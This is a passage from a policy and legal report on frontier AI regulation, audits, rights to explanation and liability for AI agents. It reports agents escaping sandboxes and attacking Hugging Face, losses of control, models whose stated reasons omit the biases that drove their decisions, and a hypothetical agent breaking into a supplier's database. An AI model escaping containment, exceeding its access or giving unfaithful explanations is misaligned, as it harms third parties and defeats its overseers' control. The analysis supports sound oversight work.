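Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill also starts at 10^26 operations, but sets its higher tiers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years and earned more than $50 million. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. The $50 million threshold would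 cover a well-funded laboratory that sells little and falls outside the state laws' heavier duties, but not a laboratory with no product.

Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. These IVOs, unlike California's, would need a federal licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections were adequate.

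If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could get an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce forced Fable 5 offline.

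The bill would also cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and requires a report within 72 hours. But it does not define "loss of control", so developers could dispute which incidents qualify.

#### From overriding state law to setting a minimum

The bill's effect on state law has been its most disputed feature. A June draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The narrower July bill would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targeted. Generally applicable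 law would have survived, so the bill would not have blocked the product liability suits or, probably, California's nuisance claim against OpenAI.

On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers let AI do most of the work in creating its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

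The industry wants a single national standard because conflicting state rules cost money, especially for small companies. That argument is reasonable for AI law in general but weak here, because the three state laws barely conflict and a company that can afford 10^26 operations is not small. The other side has a better argument, which is timing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, so the wait could exceed 18 months.

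Under a federal minimum, somebody has to decide which state laws are "more protective", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. California's 15-day reporting deadline is plainly weaker than a 72-hour one, but penalties are harder to compare. Illinois can seek $3 million for a repeat violation. The federal bill would allow only $1 million, but it would count each day as a separate violation. If courts compared the laws one provision at a time, developers might have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

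Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety rules (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but a Republican president can still veto those rules. None of the three speakers at a December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

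### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Developers have also promised some of the same things voluntarily. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the external reviewer and makes sure problems get fixed. Companies are also supposed to ensure that their models do not break into other systems.

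The accord creates no legal duty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories will meet to develop standards themselves. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and much of what the auditor looks for. The accord may still have some legal effect, because a company that falsely claims in public to have an outside auditor could face a deception claim like the one in California's suit.

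A separate promise concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and follow its models as staff build and test them. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026). Embedded evaluators could ask about a problem while it is happening, such as an agent still running two hours after it left its sandbox, whereas an annual auditor reconstructs events from records.

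Bank supervision shows that outside reviewers who work closely with a company can become reluctant to challenge it. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks. Those examiners had legal authority, whereas an AI developer can ask an evaluator to leave if the evaluator's access depends on the company's promise.

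### Who pays the auditor

SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act both have the developer choose and pay its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Keith reports that Utah legislators are also considering mandatory audits, and that one of them told the December panel they were discussing how to prevent this conflict.

Credit-rating agencies are a warning about letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Before 2008, banks that bundled home loans into securities paid the agencies that rated them, and a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year.

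The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both prohibit payment that depends on an audit's results, but that rule would not have fixed the ratings problem, because much of the pressure on rating agencies came from the hope of future business. AI auditors may feel this pressure more. Only a few companies could qualify as very large developers, so an IVO with four clients of similar size would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

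Financial auditing suggests that auditors' conflicts of interest are manageable even when the client pays. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from consulting for it than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Public companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors hire them, auditors cannot sell most consulting services to the same client, and the lead partner must change every five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing public companies.

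There is evidence that the inspections help. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States and found that those in countries that let the board inspect them reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls more often than those in countries that did not. The FRONTIER Act has some similar safeguards. IVOs would have to disclose their funding, the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check their findings, and an IVO could lose its licence for approving a model that turned out to be inadequately protected.

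A more thorough solution is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely than the usual ones to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories they visited then polluted less. A government could fund AI audits through a levy on developers and assign the auditors itself. This would be fairly easy to run because there are so few companies to cover, and it seems better than relying on conflict-of-interest rules.

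But it would not create more auditors. The people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them mostly work for developers, used to, or may want to. Since working on the Carnegie study, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Waiting periods before an auditor can join a client would help, but strict ones could leave too few people to do the audits.

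The FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Plaintiffs could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, an IVO might be unable to get insurance against a billion-dollar accident. But fear of being sued is one reason financial auditors are careful, and the bill would remove that fear even for a grossly careless IVO. Capping damages instead would preserve some of it.

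### What the auditor checks, and what happens next

A compliance audit can only be as demanding as the document it checks against. If a developer promises "appropriate" monitoring in its framework, an auditor will struggle to find a violation, while a competitor that promises to review every test within an hour can fail. Strict promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that lawmakers first have to define what an audit measures, and suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That organisation already has a standard for managing AI, but a company with well-run procedures can still have an unsafe sandbox.

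The FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and having IVOs judge whether safeguards are adequate. The bill calls safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and the worst accident would cost $10 trillion, the model would pass as long as the probability of that accident is below 1%. No test can establish such a probability for an event that has never happened, and the standard would allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. An IVO could more reliably judge specific matters, such as whether an agent can reach the internet from its sandbox.

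The auditor also needs access to unreleased models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Illinois requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, according to the legislative summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so the audit should cover those risks too. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly extend the IVO's work to internal models and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, such as confidentiality, but the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. An auditor with access to the logs could have counted OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control without waiting for a subpoena.

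An audit can find a problem without anyone fixing it. In Illinois, a bad report goes to the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That makes the auditor part of a forum in Bovens's sense. But the maximum penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to be audited, and may be less than the cost of delaying a release. Publication could hurt a company more than the penalty if business customers or insurers read the reports and the redactions leave in enough detail to be useful.

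Under the federal bill, a developer that broke its own framework would be subject to daily penalties, which could reach $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. It is not clear that these penalties would cover a developer that followed a framework its IVO considered inadequate. That developer would have to describe how it planned to respond, and could be fined for failing to do so or for misrepresenting its plans, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Secretary could intervene only if the risk became catastrophic and imminent. Congress could address this by letting the Under Secretary order a correction by a fixed date, a power the European Commission already has under Article 93 of the AI Act.

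## The right to challenge a decision made by an AI system

Audits check a developer's procedures and are reported to officials, so they do little for a person whom a bank or an employer has turned down. That person may want the right to know that software was involved, to get an explanation, to have a human review the decision, or to have it changed. The law often grants one of these rights without the others. For example, a company may have to disclose that it used AI without having to explain its decision, and a human reviewer may confirm a bad decision.

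### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

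The word "solely" seems to leave an easy way around the rule, in which one company calculates a score and another formally decides. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

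The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the CJEU reasoned, the agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally lacks the information. OQ could not have got an explanation from either. The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a company can violate it even if nobody complains.

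The judgment leaves unclear how heavily a customer must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so a bank that overrules its software in a fifth of cases might or might not be covered. It is also unclear how the ruling applies to AI vendors, because SCHUFA was a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A software vendor that acts only on its customer's instructions is usually a processor, and the applicant would have to direct most requests to the customer.

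A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of several drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated.

### How much explanation a company owes

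The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, not in Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of that argument. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent even suggested that her credit was very good.

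The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data and of the result. The company has to give this explanation even if its system is complicated. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose its formula, but the court said that sending someone a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

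If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. Austria had a law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at risk, but the European Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

This seems a fair compromise, because a lender's competitors have an interest in its formula and a rejected customer usually does not need it. But the process is slow, and few people would go through it over a phone contract. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and more than five years later the customer was still trying to enforce that ruling.

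### Has EU reform changed Article 22?

Article 22 remains in force unchanged, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The new text would have listed the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let a company call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Companies could have automated more decisions about applicants without asking for their consent.

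National governments seem to have resisted this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will start only once Parliament has agreed its own position, so the change could still return.

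### Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds two rights for individuals. Under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not guarantee the complainant a decision. Data protection law is stronger because a person can ask a court to fully review an authority's decision on their complaint, as the CJEU confirmed in SCHUFA.

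Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision significantly affects them, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure.

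Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made with help from AI. A recruiter who reads an AI ranking and then chooses whom to interview would probably have to explain the ranking's role. But Article 86 does not provide human review or a way to change the result, and it applies only where other EU law does not give the same right.

The right to challenge a decision made by an AI system has almost no practical effect yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Act's postponement of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 did not cover it. However, the right depends on a system being "high-risk", and the article that classifies recruitment and lending software as high-risk was postponed. A claimant could argue that the Act's list of high-risk uses is enough by itself, but no court has accepted this. The duties that would make an explanation possible,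 such as keeping logs and telling people that a high-risk system is involved, also start only in December 2027. Even then, the Act generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so some applicants may wait longer.

### Britain, Colorado and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on this took effect in February 2026, companies can generally make solely automated decisions on any ordinary legal basis. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A company must still tell people about a significant automated decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which should include cases where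 a reviewer approves everything.

In 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, a company that lets software materially influence a decision about, for example, a job or a loan must say so beforehand. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, but the company has to provide that review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

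In California, privacy regulations give people notice of automated decisions, an explanation on request and a right to opt out, and businesses must comply by the same date. An employer can offer an appeal to a human who has the power to overturn the decision instead of an opt-out. In hiring, an employer doesn't have to offer either if the tool only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. California's 2026 limit on leaving dismissals to AI alone covers employees but not job applicants.

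| | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Changing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right to contest |
| EU, AI Act (in practice from December 2027) | Yes | Yes, even if a human decided | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right to contest |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Yes | After an adverse decision | If commercially reasonable | Correction of data and reconsideration |
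| California (from January 2027) | Yes | On request | If the business chooses to offer an appeal | Reviewer can overturn |

A right to contest obliges the company to reconsider its decision, but none of these laws guarantees a different result. If the company reaches the same conclusion, the person needs an authority or a court that can find the decision unlawful, for instance because it relied on wrong data or was discriminatory.

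### Suing the vendor

American job applicants have relied mainly on discrimination law, which does not require them to show that a decision was fully automated. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

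Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA had said of the banks. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the job of screening out applicants to its software. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the relevant period.

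Those rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated. But the agency theory suits cases where no single employer can see a pattern of rejections. Each employer that rejected Mobley knew only about its own decision, while Workday might be able to compare thousands. The theory probably would not apply to the developer of a general-purpose model inside such a product, because the employers would not have delegated any hiring work to that developer.

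In January 2026 two applicants sought something closer to an explanation when they sued Eightfold, another hiring software company. They argue that its scores are consumer reports under federal credit-reporting law. If they are right, applicants could see the reports and dispute mistakes. American borrowers are already better off, because a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, whatever software it used.

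### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an Austrian logistics company receives 2,000 applications for a planning job. It uses a hiring agent from a software vendor, and the agent runs on another company's general-purpose model. The agent reads each CV, looks up the applicant online and gives a score out of 100. It emails a rejection to everyone who scores below 60. One applicant, who scored 54, asks why their application was rejected.

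Article 22 applies because no human was involved. The employer might argue that automation was necessary to enter into a contract with someone. EU regulators' guidelines from 2018 accept that argument for a job that attracts tens of thousands of applications, so it is harder to make for 2,000. Even if the argument succeeds, the applicant is entitled to an explanation and a human review, and she should ask the employer for both.

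The employer can explain the criteria it chose, why it set the threshold at 60 and what it sent to the vendor. It does not know how the agent arrived at a score of 54 from the applicant's CV. The vendor can explain its instructions to the model, and its logs should show which version of the model it used and which web pages the agent read. If the agent had found a different person with the same name, only the vendor could discover it. The developer can describe the model's training and any biases it found in tests, and the AI Act may require it to document some of this information for the vendor. It probably does not know who the applicant is, and it cannot explain why the model's output was 54 instead of 64.

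The vendor can still find out what made a difference by running the application again with one thing changed. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the vendor would need to run each version several times. If 20 runs of the original average 54 and 20 runs without her two-year career break average 66, the break is probably why she was not offered an interview. The employer could then tell her so, which is the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for credit profiles. The method works only if the vendor has kept the same model and web pages. It can also miss factors that matter only in combination, and it will miss any factor the vendor did not think to test.

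### Whether a model's reasons are its real reasons

The law requires an explanation to give the principles actually applied. Asking the model why it gave her 54 would be a much easier way to get them, but research gives good reason to doubt that its answer would include them.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The test was artificial, since employers do not put hints to the answer in job applications.

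Research on hiring found the same problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen CVs that differed only in signs of race and sex. When given realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%, but justified their choices in neutral terms. Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for hidden factors in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found that models' decisions also depended on factors such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish or formality of writing, which the models did not give as reasons.

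Some evidence points the other way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025), an earlier study of ordinary factual questions, measured how often models justified contradictory answers to the same question asked in two ways. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Better models may contradict themselves less, but a consistent model can still leave out what influenced its answer. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products. An employer should treat a model's stated reasons as suggestions of what to test.

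### Whether human reviewers correct mistakes

A human reviewer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will stop using their own judgement and simply approve the AI's suggestions, and recent experiments support this concern.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, and when its bias was severe they followed it in about 90% of cases. Taking a test beforehand that made participants think about their own prejudices reduced the effect by 13%.

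In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose answers they had secretly made right or wrong. Compared with people who had no assistant, those with one were 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. A company could reasonably conclude that AI advice is worth having since the assistant is usually right, but that does not help a person who is asking for review because the AI was wrong about them.

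These experiments tested people making a first decision with AI advice. A reviewer who handles a complaint starts with a reason to suspect a mistake and can read the applicant's side, which may make them more sceptical, but there is much less evidence on whether it does. Employers could collect that evidence by recording how often reviewers overturn decisions, and by slipping in some cases with known errors to see whether reviewers notice them.

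For oversight to be effective, the reviewer also needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts. With agents, the information is the hardest of these to get, because a supervisor may see only the final output when the mistake happened several steps earlier. In the hiring example, a reviewer who sees the CV, the score and a coherent explanation could not tell that the agent had read a stranger's profile. The reviewer needs the vendor's logs, and the employer should secure access to them in the contract before it rejects anyone.

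### Harm without a decision to contest

All the rights so far depend on a decision about a person, but an AI agent can also harm people without deciding anything about them. Reed and colleagues use the word "recipient" for someone who experiences an AI's action but had no part in producing it. The owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package from Anthropic's model were recipients in this sense. The model had not assessed them or refused them anything, so they had no decision to appeal.

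It is not always clear what counts as a decision. The CJEU reads the term broadly, and under the GDPR's preamble it can include a measure. If an agent cancels one patient's hospital appointment because it judges her likely to miss it, she could probably invoke Article 22. If the agent crashes the hospital's booking server while trying to finish another task, hundreds of patients may lose their appointments, but each would have fewer rights to an explanation than she does, because the agent has not evaluated any of them.

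Other laws cover parts of this gap. If the agent obtained personal data, data protection law may require the organisation that held it to notify the people concerned. People can also ask a company what data it has about them. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain, though only about a breach of the Act. Victims can sue for compensation, but they first have to find out that an AI agent was responsible and who was running it. Australia's government learned about the agent in the Medicare portal only when OpenAI told it, and an individual is even less likely to discover an agent's involvement without help.

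A right to an account of what an agent did would depend on detailed logs, which can contain other people's private information. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping records in layers, so that a victim, a regulator and a court can each see only what they are entitled to see. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment already sets out a similar arrangement for trade secrets, in which the authority or court inspects the full information first. But that procedure is available only to someone who can identify an automated decision.

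## Whether to extend existing law or write new rules for AI agents

If an AI agent harms someone without making a decision about them, that person's main recourse is to claim compensation. Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary liability law can handle such claims or whether agents need their own rules.

Suppose a furniture maker with 12 employees builds a purchasing agent on another company's general-purpose model. The owner tells it to find oak at the lowest price by Friday. The agent tries the website of a timber wholesaler the firm has never dealt with, but the site blocks automated visitors. The agent gets in through an old staff login page and corrupts the order database while trying to reserve stock, which costs the wholesaler $2 million. The furniture maker has assets of $300,000. Nobody told the agent to break in, and nobody at the furniture maker or the model's developer knew about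 it until the wholesaler complained.

### The human choices behind the break-in

The case for using existing law starts from the fact that people made all the choices that led the agent to that login page. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, bases this argument on how machine learning works. Training cannot begin until a person specifies an objective function, a mathematical statement of what the system should maximise or minimise. People then make further choices about the model and its use. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, arranges all of these in five layers:

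| Layer | Who chooses | What they choose | In the timber case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developer | What training rewards | Rewarding the model for finishing tasks |
| 1. Training | Developer | Data, design and corrective feedback | How firmly the model learned to respect access controls |
| 2. Deployment | Deployer | Instructions, tools and safeguards | Open web access with no list of approved suppliers |
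| 3. Use | User | The specific request | The lowest price, by Friday |
| 4. Continuing care | Operator and user | Whether to watch for failures and correct them | Nobody checked what the agent was doing |

Hilbert would have a court ask three questions at each layer. The first is how far the party intended the result, or should have expected it. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The die's maker chooses its shape and weighting, though not any particular roll, and should answer for the kinds of bad result those choices were likely to produce. If the furniture maker had told the agent to get past the block, the company's intention would have been much more specific and its share of the blame larger.

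The second question is whether the party's choice caused the harm, and whether a reasonable alternative would have made that kind of harm less likely. The third is how to divide the cost. If the parties' contributions cannot be separated, a court can make any one party pay in full, so the wholesaler might be able to collect from the developer. Hilbert thinks the chain of human choices would break only if a system replaced its objective with one that did not derive from any person's. He says no existing system can do this.

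Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) says that many scholars wrongly assume AI is uniquely disruptive, which he calls "technological exceptionalism". Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can foresee every complication well enough to design a new framework from scratch. It proposes that courts instead update agency law (the rules on acting for someone else) as cases arise.

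Hilbert overstates how far the courts have gone. He writes that the court in the Workday case held a company liable for AI hiring software, but the judge only allowed the claim to proceed. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over AI and social media.

### When nobody chose the act

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider agrees with Hilbert that people shape every step of building an AI system, but finds that the law offers very few remedies when the result is unsafe. Human involvement alone does not make someone liable, because a claimant usually has to prove a particular person's intent or carelessness and show that it caused the damage.

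Intention is the hardest of these to find in the timber case. Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's belongings, and American courts have applied it to computer systems. The claimant must show that somebody meant to interfere, but the furniture maker's owner only meant to buy oak.

Foreseeability depends on how a court describes the risk, and the legal test does not specify which description to use. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that a user may not fully choose the steps that lead to harm, and the developer may not specifically foresee them. If the judge describes the risk as "an agent enters a system without permission", the developer should have expected it, but nobody could have expected "an agent corrupts a timber database through a forgotten login page".

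Causation becomes harder to prove as agents delegate work. The purchasing agent might have hired a search agent from another company, which found the login page and passed it back. *How to Count AIs* notes that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that even a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models. Investigators might be unable to tell which agent did the damage, let alone whose design choice led to it. An AIhub article makes a stronger argument, that lawyers developed their methods of finding fault for human agents, sequential decisions and traceable causes, and that AI agents violate all three assumptions.

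This goes too far, because negligence does not require intention and the argument from unpredictability gets weaker with each published incident. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer now knows, or ought to know, that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so it cannot use unpredictability as an excuse. The causation problem is more serious, but it is mostly a lack of evidence. Hilbert accepts this and suggests that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company can show that it took adequate care. The EU's new product liability rules contain similar presumptions. As a model for dividing the cost, he points to the American law on toxic waste sites, under which a polluter may owe the whole clean-up bill unless it can prove a smaller share.

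The wholesaler probably has a good negligence claim against the furniture maker, which could have limited the agent to approved suppliers with an afternoon's work. One obstacle, which would exist without AI, is the limits on claims for purely financial loss. To avoid them, the wholesaler would have to argue that the corrupted database was damaged property. Even if it won, it could recover at most $300,000 of its $2 million loss. A claim against the developer would be worth more, but the wholesaler would have to show that a careful developer would have trained or restricted the model differently.

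### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI agents to animals, which also cause harm without being people. Medieval English law treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* The researchers similarly sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether an owner is responsible for them.

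| | An owner answers for it | No owner answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock says that giving an agent access to money makes it much more dangerous. The purchasing agent can spend money and roam the web, so it is closer to a pit bull than its routine job suggests. Under the traditional common law, an owner who already knew that a dog was dangerous had to pay for a bite without proof of carelessness. Many American states now extend that liability to a first bite. By analogy, a developer that knew its model had broken into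 other systems would owe the wholesaler compensation however careful it had been, though the furniture maker might never have heard of those incidents.

The analogy is less convincing for wolves. *Harvard Magazine* describes the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was running those agents and could switch them off. Many other agents that seem ownerless probably have an owner whom the victim cannot identify or who has forgotten about them. Weinstock compares a forgotten agent to a stray dog. A true wolf would have to find and pay for its own computing power. Blycha and colleagues cite October 2026 research by Anthropic suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, so such an agent may not stay hypothetical for long.

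Existing law works reasonably well when an AI agent's owner is known and can pay, but badly when the victim cannot find the owner or the damage exceeds the owner's assets. The second problem also affects the largest developers' incentive to be careful.

### Why a developer might decline a worthwhile precaution

American judges often use the Hand formula to decide whether someone was negligent, as JOLT Digest notes. Judge Learned Hand set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If a precaution only reduces the risk, judges should compare its burden with the reduction in expected loss.

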